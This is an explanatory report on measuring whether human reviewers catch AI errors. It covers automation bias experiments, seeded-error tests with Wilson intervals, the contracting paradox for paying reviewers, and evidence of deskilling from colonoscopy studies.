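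Other experiments found that explanations had no clear effect on over-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable and gave them advice that was right 75% of the time. With explanations, people accepted 74.6% of the right advice, compared with 69.9% without them. They overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

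Their decisions still became more accurate overall, because most of the advice was right. If the AI is right 75% of the time and people accept all its advice 5 percentage points more often, they gain 0.75 × 5 points from the right advice and lose 0.25 × 5 points from the wrong advice, a net gain of 2.5 points. If the AI is right only 25% of the time, the same change lowers their accuracy by 2.5 points. An assessor told that explanations improved accuracy in a trial should therefore ask for separate results on wrong advice.

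Explanations also made no significant difference to reliance in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a fact-checking experiment with 208 participants. Participants followed 35.5% of the AI's wrong verdicts when they saw no explanation, 39.5% when the AI justified its verdict and 32.1% when it explained its uncertainty. These rates are much lower than Kim's, perhaps because participants could choose to "do more research" instead of committing to an answer.

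Showing people arguments for and against an answer may reduce over-reliance. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high-school graduates judged answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. The paper's accuracy figures imply that people accepted about 53% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 58% when they also saw an explanation arguing for it, and 47% when they saw arguments for and against it. But each figure comes from only 25 people and about 100 judgements, so the differences may be due to chance.

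### The cost of checking

An older set of experiments offers the most useful account of why the results differ. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The explanation was a line along the AI's proposed path, which went through a wall if the AI was wrong.

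In small mazes (10 by 10 squares), the line did not change over-reliance. People could easily solve these mazes themselves, so the line saved them almost no effort. It made no clear difference in medium mazes either, but in the largest ones (50 by 50), people who saw the line followed the AI's wrong advice less often. Checking whether a line runs into a wall is much easier than solving a maze of that size.

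The researchers then replaced the line with written directions listing every step left, right, up or down. These contained the same information but took more effort to check, and they worked no better than no explanation. In another study, people over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. If so, an explanation helps when it makes checking much easier than doing the task, and when the error is visible in it.

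One wrong answer in the experiment by Kim and colleagues was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. This was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which a reader can quickly see is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself in this way, and with 83.3% when it did not. However, only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had contradictions, and the researchers had not planted them, so those questions may also have differed in other ways.

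Links to sources helped too. When wrong answers came with sources but no explanation, agreement fell to 68.2%. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. Warren and colleagues put the evidence one click away in the same window, and 64% of their participants opened both documents for every claim. Explanations reduced this checking. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55 to 57% of those who had one. A good summary may save time, but it can also lead people to skip the evidence that would have exposed an error.

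Long written reasoning takes a lot of effort to check. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants who looked for errors in a model's reasoning complained that it was long and repetitive, and some turned to web searches instead. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust was mostly tied to whether they agreed with the model's output, even when its reasoning was flawed. Written reasoning may also be of limited use for monitoring a model. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of the reasoning, and cite research suggesting that even the full text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

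How hard an answer is to check does not explain everything. Palod's participants could not solve the problems either way, so if the arguments against an answer worked at all, it was probably by giving people a reason to hesitate. Nearly all the participants in these experiments were online recruits doing short tasks with little at stake. A dispatcher has more reason to check a forecast and may have less time to do it.

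An assessor can time a few reviewers as they check the AI's explanation and as they do the same task without the AI. If the times are similar, the explanation is unlikely to reduce over-reliance.

### The dependency inventory

Timing reviewers shows only whether they can check the model. To find what nobody can see in the organisation and its connections, the assessor starts with a dependency inventory, which lists everything a decision relies on and everyone who relies on its result. Most entries come from contracts, software settings and network traffic records. Staff add others, such as a colleague in another region they always phone. The assessor follows each entry at least one step further, to the supplier's own suppliers, because A's contract for forecasts may not mention the weather service.

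Part of an inventory for A's dispatcher, in the invented example, looks like this:

| What the dispatcher relies on | Who provides it | Who else relies on it | What the dispatcher can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | The forecast supplier | B and C use the same program | The number of megawatts |
| Temperatures | The weather service | B, C and D, through their own forecasts | Nothing |
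| A's 60 MW reserve | A's power stations | B, C and D, in their emergency plans | The reserve, but not the neighbours' claims on it |
| Imports in an emergency | B, C and D | Each operator relies on the other three | A figure of 180 MW in the emergency plan |
| Telephone and data network | The telephone company | All four operators | Whether it works now, but not how long its batteries last |

The third column is the hardest to fill because A's documents cannot show who relies on A. The assessor has to ask the neighbours or compare their inventories. If nobody can fill a cell, the assessor records the gap as a finding, along with the name of someone who will get the missing information.

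An inventory also goes out of date. A supplier may switch to a new model or move to another data centre without changing the contract, so someone inside the organisation has to be responsible for updating the inventory whenever a supplier changes something.

### The decision trace

An inventory lists what could matter to a decision. A decision trace follows one real decision from its first input to its final effect, and records who or what changed it on the way. The assessor should pick the decision at random from an ordinary week, because the organisation will have prepared its showcase decisions, and people tend to reconstruct the story of a famous failure with hindsight. The January shortage is easier to follow here, so this is what a trace at A would contain:

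1. At 14:00 on the day before, the weather service predicts −1 °C for the next evening.
2. At 14:05 the program forecasts a demand of 920 MW.
3. At 15:00 the dispatcher schedules 980 MW, which is the forecast plus the usual 60 MW of reserve.
4. At 07:00 the next morning, the dispatcher sees frost on the windows and changes nothing.
5. At 18:00 demand reaches 1,000 MW. A asks its neighbours for the missing 20 MW, and they are short too.

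At each step the assessor asks what the person could see, what they were allowed to change and what record they left. The dispatcher's screen showed 920 MW but not the −1 °C it was based on. A manager chose the 60 MW two years ago in a setting the dispatcher cannot open. Nobody recorded the doubts about the frost, so the next shift did not hear of them.

The time the trace takes is a measure of how opaque the organisation is. An organisation whose staff can find out in ten minutes who chose the 60 MW is fairly transparent on that point. If it takes them a week and the help of three departments, they will not find out during an emergency.

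### The planted fault

Documents show what staff could find out, but not whether they would manage it under pressure. For this the assessor plants a fault in a simulator or a copy of the system, never in the live one, and has the staff locate it. Three exercises would cover the invented operators:

- The forecasting program reads yesterday's temperatures instead of today's.
- Someone has lowered the reserve setting from 60 to 40 MW without telling the dispatcher.
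- A neighbour has closed a power station for maintenance and can no longer lend anything.

To measure detection, diagnosis and responsibility, the assessor records when someone first notices a problem, when they find its cause, and whether they call the person who can fix it. Some runs of the exercise should contain no fault, because staff who know there is one will look harder than usual and may blame a healthy component. Even so, staff will probably respond faster in an exercise than on an ordinary night.

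The time it takes to discover a problem means little until the assessor compares it with how fast the harm arrives. Suppose the dispatchers take 90 minutes to discover that a neighbour has no power to lend. That is fast enough if they are planning the next day's schedule, but too slow if they need the power within 15 minutes.

### What the dispatcher needs to see

A's dispatcher sees a forecast of 920 MW and a plan that includes 180 MW from the neighbours. A clearer explanation of the forecast might lead the dispatcher to check the temperature, but the error in the plan would remain.

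Burrell drew her distinction for algorithms, but it also helps find out why the dispatcher cannot see the neighbours' reserves. If the operators keep the figures secret because they compete for customers, they need an agreement to share them. If the figures are available but the dispatcher cannot interpret them, training would help. If the flows between four regions are too complicated for anyone to work out in their head, the operators need a shared calculation.

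Adding the neighbours' reserves to the screen would not be enough. On the January morning, the screen would correctly show 180 MW, because each neighbour has 60 MW standing by. By the evening that power is unavailable because the neighbours need it themselves. To foresee this, the dispatcher also has to know that all four forecasts use the same temperatures and all four plans count on the same reserves.

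Adding the neighbours' forecasts could even do harm. All four forecasts would agree, and the dispatcher might take this as confirmation. Mishra and colleagues saw this happen when they showed some participants two separate AI assessments of each car, one from its photographs and one from its technical data. They set the AI to be right equally often whether or not the two assessments agreed, but participants followed its advice more when the assessments agreed. Disagreement did not change their decisions. Participants who saw the separate assessments overrode 35.8% of the wrong advice, while those who did not see them overrode 41.9%. The operators could add a note that all four forecasts rely on one weather service, but they would have to test whether dispatchers act on it.

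## Measuring whether human reviewers catch the AI's errors

To measure which errors reviewers catch, an assessor has to show them wrong outputs and count how many they catch. Asking dispatchers whether they would act on a note about the shared weather service is not enough, because their answers may not match what they would do. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of research on automation describes an experiment in which every pilot who received a false alert to shut off an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would only have reduced the engine's power to idle.

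### Wrong advice and missing warnings

A reviewer makes a commission error by following a wrong recommendation, and an omission error by missing a problem that the AI did not flag. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both in a 1999 experiment, in which volunteers monitored instruments on a simulated flight. Volunteers with an automated aid that was usually right missed more of the events it failed to report than volunteers with no aid. They also followed the aid's wrong prompts when other, completely reliable instruments contradicted it. Skitka and her colleagues suggested that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence or to think through the evidence they have. *Black Box Warning* quotes them in a discussion of language models in medicine.

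Complacency means monitoring an automated system poorly because it has usually worked. Parasuraman and Manzey treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects of how people divide their attention. Both effects occur in experts and novices, and training does not easily remove them.

On the invented January morning, A's dispatcher made a commission error by accepting a forecast of 920 MW despite the frost on the windows. Suppose the program also has a light that warns of unusual weather, and it stays off because the temperatures look normal. If the dispatcher doesn't check a thermometer because the light is off, that is an omission error. A test that contains only wrong forecasts would not reveal it.

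### How confirmation became routine on the Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. It had no AI, but Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation shows how a check can be reduced to pressing a key. In the original design, operators set the treatment values in the treatment room and typed them again at a console outside, so that the computer could compare the two. Operators complained that this took too long. The manufacturer changed the software before installing the first machine, so that operators could copy the values by pressing the return key. The computer still compared the values, but it could no longer catch an error in one that the operator had copied.

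When the machine detected a minor fault, it paused and displayed the word "malfunction" with a number, and the operator could resume by pressing P. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 such faults on some days, hardly any of which put a patient at risk. In Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the machine paused with "Malfunction 54" and wrongly showed that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator pressed P, and the machine delivered a second overdose. She couldn't hear or see the patient because the intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged.

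A software fault, not the operator, caused the overdoses, and the manufacturer had left out the hardware safeguards of earlier models. But anyone who counted her keystrokes as human approval would have concluded that a person was supervising every treatment. A better measure is how often reviewers do something other than confirm when asked to. If they approve 10,000 recommendations in a row, either the AI is excellent or nobody is checking, and an assessor cannot tell which from the approval log.

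### Why reviewers miss errors

Divided attention is probably the best-documented cause. Complacency is most common when people have other work to do by hand while they monitor the machine. People also look less carefully where the machine has found nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which mammogram readers typically found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had marked the image as clear. In those cases, they also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

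Rare errors give reviewers little reason to stay alert. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and a reviewer sees 20 a day, the reviewer will see a wrong one every 50 working days on average. Parasuraman and Manzey report that complacency drops sharply when a machine's reliability varies over time, but does not drop with practice.

High workload, complex tasks and short deadlines all make automation bias more likely, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, a paper on liability for medical AI. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated from tissue images whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of the sample. Wrong AI advice changed their minds about as often with time pressure as without it, but their estimates ended up further from the truth when they were under time pressure. These comparisons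 are descriptive, because the researchers had too little usable data for their planned statistical tests.

Some reviewers defer to the AI because they think it knows better. Macnamara (2026) warns that people may favour an AI's information over a person's even when the AI is less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, says that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often.

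Disagreeing with the AI can also be bad for the reviewer even when it is right for the organisation. Suppose, in the invented example, that A's dispatcher sees a 5% chance of a shortage that would cost A $200,000. Another 40 MW of reserve would prevent it and cost $4,000. The expected loss without the reserve is 0.05 × $200,000 = $10,000, so A should want to buy it. But there will probably be no shortage, and the dispatcher will then have to explain why they overruled a good forecast and wasted $4,000. If they follow the forecast and it fails, they can blame the supplier. Training will not help much, because the dispatcher already understands the situation.

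### Experiments with clinicians

Medicine has produced the strongest experiments, partly because clinicians can review old or invented cases without risk to patients. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

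| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. No radiologist read the mammograms without AI suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many they would have misjudged anyway.

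Later trials used language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the groups did equally well on the rest, the difference on the faulty cases was about 28 points. Both groups had ChatGPT,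 so the trial does not show how physicians would have done without its advice.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. They answered alone first, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Because the researchers had both answers, they could calculate two rates that matter for appropriate reliance:

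- When the physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time.
- When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time.

Both rates should be close to 100%. Physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI's wrong one, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. These numbers are small, and errors with plausible sources may also have been harder to spot for other reasons.

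An assessor who compares such results has to check the denominator of each percentage. In the pathology experiment, wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, which was reported as an automation bias rate of about 7%. But the 560 include assessments where this error was impossible, because the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. Calculated the same way, the rate for Chanda's physicians would be 17 in 736, or 2%, but they made the error in 17 of the 48 cases where it was possible, or 35%. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites an older finding that clinicians dropped a correct decision in favour of wrong advice in 6% of all cases.

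Automation bias also occurs outside planned experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites research on electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### When reviewers resist, and when the pair does better

In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and the last group were civil servants. Participants in the second experiment showed selective adherence, meaning that they followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about the person they were judging. The civil servants did not, perhaps because a recent scandal about discriminatory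 decisions on childcare benefits had made them wary. Selective adherence means that reviewers can have a good average catch rate but a poor one for a particular group, so assessors should plant errors that affect different kinds of people.

Reviewers may also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. Some of the physicians with access could have got a better answer from the model, but either did not get it or did not believe it. A campaign against automation bias could lead reviewers to reject more good advice.

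Large trials in real clinics are more encouraging than the experiments with planted errors. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76). Sánchez also notes that the evidence of harm from AI comes mostly from smaller or weaker studies. The two sets of results are compatible because the AI is usually right, so screening can improve overall even if reviewers miss many of the AI's errors.

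*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* checked whether doctors copied a chatbot's assessments by comparing their clinical notes with those of doctors without it. A classifier could hardly tell the notes apart. This is weaker evidence against copying than it sounds, because doctors can follow advice without it showing in the style or content of their notes, and the study didn't plant errors for them to catch.

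*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

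The average hides a useful split. When people alone were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Two tasks from a single experiment, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI, illustrate this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising bird species | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

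Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If so, a human reviewer adds least where the AI outperforms the reviewers, and most of the AI systems in these experiments were much weaker than today's. A reviewer may still be worth having where the AI is better, because we can't learn about rare, serious errors from an average score.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that only ten included feedback telling participants whether they had been right. Human–AI pairs tended to do better than the better partner alone when they had this feedback (g = 0.12) and worse when they did not (g = −0.17). The evidence is tentative because the interval for the difference just includes zero and no experiment directly compared feedback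 with no feedback. Jobs also differ in how much feedback they provide. Dispatchers see actual demand every evening, but a loan officer never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so an assessor should not expect results from one kind of job to carry over to the other.

### The contracting paradox

Paying people to check an AI becomes very expensive once the AI is almost never wrong. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

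In their model the AI is wrong with probability p. A reviewer who makes an effort catches a wrong output with probability q, so an error gets through with probability p(1 − q). The employer cannot see effort and therefore pays for results. In the simplest case, the reviewer receives R for every final output that is correct, and the argument goes as follows:

1. A reviewer who approves everything earns R whenever the AI is right, or R(1 − p) on average.
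2. Careful review also earns R whenever the reviewer corrects an error, which adds R × p × q.
3. Careful review costs the reviewer effort worth c, so it is worthwhile only if R × p × q is at least c.
4. The employer therefore has to pay R ≥ c / (p × q).

Suppose a careful check takes $1 worth of the reviewer's effort and catches 70% of errors. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, R, the payment for each correct output, must be at least 1 / (0.01 × 0.7) = $143 to make the check worth the effort. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, R must be ten times higher, at least $1,429.

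Checking a random sample of outputs does not avoid this problem, because an employer who verifies one output in ten has to pay ten times as much for each verified output, so the total is the same. Yin and colleagues show that the problem affects every scheme based only on how many outputs are correct. Other schemes might reduce it, but the paper proves only that their payments must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p), which rises by half, rather than tenfold, when p drops from 1% to 0.1%.

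The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three ways firms may respond: delay better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. The last option is consistent with an earlier model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), in which an organisation that wants effort from its staff may invest less in the AI's reliability.

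How far this applies to a hospital or a control room depends on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, whereas a doctor may check a prescription because a patient could die. It also assumes that employers can reward reviewers but can't threaten to dismiss them, and that they pay for correct outputs. Employers could pay for corrected errors instead, which would bring the average cost back down to $1 per recommendation. But at an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer would make only one correction in about 1,429 recommendations, so each correction would have to earn $1,429. Few people would work hard for such a rare reward, and the employer would need to know that each correction was right.

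Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant known errors and pay reviewers a bonus for each one they catch. If 2% of recommendations contain a planted error, a bonus of 1 / (0.02 × 0.7) = $71 makes the effort worthwhile however reliable the AI becomes. The average cost is again $1 per recommendation. The proof assumes that reviewers cannot tell a planted error from a real output before they check it.

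### Fewer errors, each more likely to pass

A drop in vigilance does not necessarily make a better AI a bad bargain. Consider 10,000 recommendations, with invented catch rates:

| | Older AI | Newer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations that are wrong | 1% | 0.1% |
| Errors | 100 | 10 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 70% | 20% |
| Errors that get through | 30 | 8 |

With the newer AI, 22 fewer errors get past the reviewers. If all errors are equally harmful, the organisation should adopt it, even if its reviewers are bored. But each error now has an 80% chance of getting past them, up from 30%, which matters if the rare errors are the most serious.

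Suppose each AI makes five large errors, so the newer one improves only by making fewer small ones. On average, 1.5 of the five get past the reviewers with the older AI and 4 with the newer one. If a small error costs $1,000 and a large one $100,000, the older AI's missed errors cost 28.5 × $1,000 + 1.5 × $100,000 = $178,500, and the newer AI's cost 4 × $1,000 + 4 × $100,000 = $404,000. The loss more than doubles even though the number of missed errors falls by almost three quarters.

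The newer AI does more total damage if the average error that gets through is more than 30 / 8 = 3.75 times as harmful as before. An assessor therefore needs separate catch rates for large errors, which are the hardest to get because large errors are so rare in the records.

### A seeded-error test

In a seeded-error test, the assessor plants known errors among ordinary outputs and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this with luggage scanners, whose software inserts images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags.

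Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors. The catch rate is 45 / 60 = 75%, but another 60 errors would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for a proportion, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p̂ = 0.75, n = 60 and z = 1.96, the value for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 63% to 84%. If the organisation had promised to catch 80% of errors, this result wouldn't show whether it had kept that promise. If reviewers had caught 15 errors out of 20, the interval would be 53% to 89%, and with 180 out of 240 it would be 69% to 80%.

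The total can also mislead by hiding differences between types of error. If reviewers caught 27 of 30 planted wrong recommendations but only 18 of 30 planted missing warnings, their catch rates would be 90% and 60%. The confidence interval for missing warnings would be 42% to 75%, so wide that the assessor would want to plant more of them before drawing conclusions.

To measure automation bias, the assessor compares the 75% with the results of similar staff who review the same cases without the AI. If they also get 75% right, the cases are simply hard, but if they get 95% right, the AI is probably misleading the reviewers. The assessor also counts how often reviewers overrule correct outputs, because a useless reviewer who rejects everything would still catch all 60 planted errors.

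Several details decide whether the result means anything:

- Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when or on which outputs.
- Planted errors should resemble the AI's real mistakes, including some that look convincing. A forecast of zero megawatts tests very little.
- Someone other than the reviewer must hold the list and stop each planted error before it reaches a patient, a customer or a power station.
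- If each reviewer sees several planted errors, their answers are related, and the true interval is wider than the formula gives.
- Reviewers should learn afterwards what they missed, because the test may be the only feedback they get.

The hardest problem is how often to plant errors. If the real error rate is 0.1% and the assessor plants errors in 10% of outputs, reviewers soon notice and pay more attention than usual, so the test overstates what they catch on an ordinary day. In the invented example, each dispatcher's shift receives one forecast a day. To plant 60 errors at a rate of one in 100, an operator would need 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. The four operators could run the test together in a simulator and finish it in weeks, but they should treat the share of errors caught as an upper estimate. If the dispatchers miss a third of the errors in the simulator, they probably miss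 more at work.

### Remedies aimed at the reviewer

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Reviewers then have their own judgement to compare with the output. This does not eliminate over-reliance, since Chanda's physicians all decided first and still gave up a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong. A clinical trial summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026) tested the AI as both a first and a second opinion. Both did better than conventional resources, but neither was automatically better than the AI alone.

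Having reviewers decide first also duplicates work. Suppose it adds three minutes per recommendation and raises the catch rate for the newer AI from 20% to 50%. Over 10,000 recommendations containing ten errors, reviewers would spend another 500 hours and catch three more errors, or about 167 hours per extra error caught. If the organisation can identify the riskiest tenth of recommendations, and these contain half the errors, using the procedure only on them would take 50 hours and catch 1.5 more errors, or about 33 hours each. Whether either approach is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does.

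Rotation brings in a fresh reviewer before attention fades, but the argument for it is mostly indirect. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruption and heavy caseloads, but a manager can't work out from this how often to rotate reviewers. Each handover can also lose information, such as the dispatcher's doubts about the frost.

Limiting reviewers' workload gives them more time to check, but requires more staff or fewer decisions. Giving each of 10,000 recommendations two minutes instead of one raises the review time from 167 hours to 333. The pathology experiment suggests that more time may make the resulting errors smaller but not rarer, so an organisation should measure both their size and their frequency. Adding a second reviewer doubles the staff time and may catch few extra errors. In aviation experiments, crews of two were no better than single pilots at noticing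 what the automation had missed.

Changes to the screen cost less. Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their own decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Accountability could backfire if reviewers also face worse consequences for disagreeing with the AI. A manager who wants reviewers to speak up has to protect those who overrule the AI for a good reason and turn out to be wrong.

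*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested another change to the screen with 72 physicians. As in the Pakistani trial, researchers planted errors in three of ChatGPT's six recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The three models could probably detect the planted errors, but they might also make ChatGPT's own mistakes, and a green light would then make a wrong answer more convincing.

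| Remedy | When it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first | Few decisions, high stakes | The work takes place twice |
| Rotation | Long periods of monitoring | Information lost at handover |
| Workload limits | Reviewers who have no time to check | More staff, or slower service |
| Ratings from other models | Many decisions, and errors that other models can see | False reassurance when the models share a mistake |

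The four operators could adopt the first of these with little extra work. A dispatcher who handles one forecast a day might need five minutes to look at a thermometer and write down an estimate before opening the program. At that rate, a claims handler with 200 cases a day would need more than 16 extra hours.

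## Tracking loss of skill, trust and human agency over time

A seeded-error test measures how well reviewers catch errors on the day they take it. Two years later the same people might do worse, even if nobody has changed the AI, the screen or the staffing. People who rely on an AI get less practice, which makes its output harder for them to check, so they rely on it more.

In "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper on industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how this loop starts. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that nobody knew how to automate, including taking over when the machine fails. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has watched screens for years may have lost the skill to run the plant by hand. Operators also tend to take over when something is wrong with the plant, which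 requires more skill than running it normally. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in. She also noted that the first operators to monitor machines had learned the job by hand, but their successors would not have.

A person can also lose track of a situation within a single shift without losing any skill, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied people using an expert system for a navigation task. When the system failed, those with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from working on a problem to watching a machine work on it. A dispatcher who is out of the loop may need only a few minutes and a good display to catch up, whereas one who has lost the skill needs practice.

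An invented calculation shows that the slow loop can run in either direction. Let S be the share of bad forecasts that a dispatcher could recognise unaided. Suppose that dispatchers also work out the forecast themselves on that share of days, because people practise what they feel able to do. A full year of practice adds 10 percentage points to S, and a year with none removes 20. Skill in the next year is then:

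S + 0.10 × S − 0.20 × (1 − S) = 1.3 × S − 0.20

A dispatcher who starts at 70% reaches 79% after five years, while one who starts at 60% drops to 42%. The starting level that separates improvement from decline is two thirds, though it would differ with other rates. An organisation cannot tell from a single test which way its staff are heading. Requiring every dispatcher to write down an estimate before opening the program breaks the loop, because practice then no longer depends on how able they feel.

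### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs mark suspicious spots on the video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a program in late 2021. The program was then on some days and off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

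The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had almost 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. On days with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than their earlier rate without it.

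The study was observational, so something else that changed that winter may have caused the drop. Workload is the obvious candidate. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that tired or hurried doctors might find less. He also asked whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months or had only changed their habits.

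Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while removing the scope. This would have shown whether the doctors were rushing. She also suspects that differences between the two groups of patients still affected the result after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues add that rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those high rates were partly due to luck.

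The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which calls deskilling "a contested first signal", gives weight to another objection, that this fall was not statistically significant. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number fell by 20% and the detection rate fell by 21%. The two measures agree, and the number per colonoscopy is just noisier. A more reassuring result is that doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). But these are rare, and the confidence interval allows for a change of almost half in either direction.

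*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no deskilling. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp (a growth, not necessarily an adenoma) of at least 5 mm.

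| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. They also seemed to do better afterwards, but this gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations, since some did very few in the last phase.

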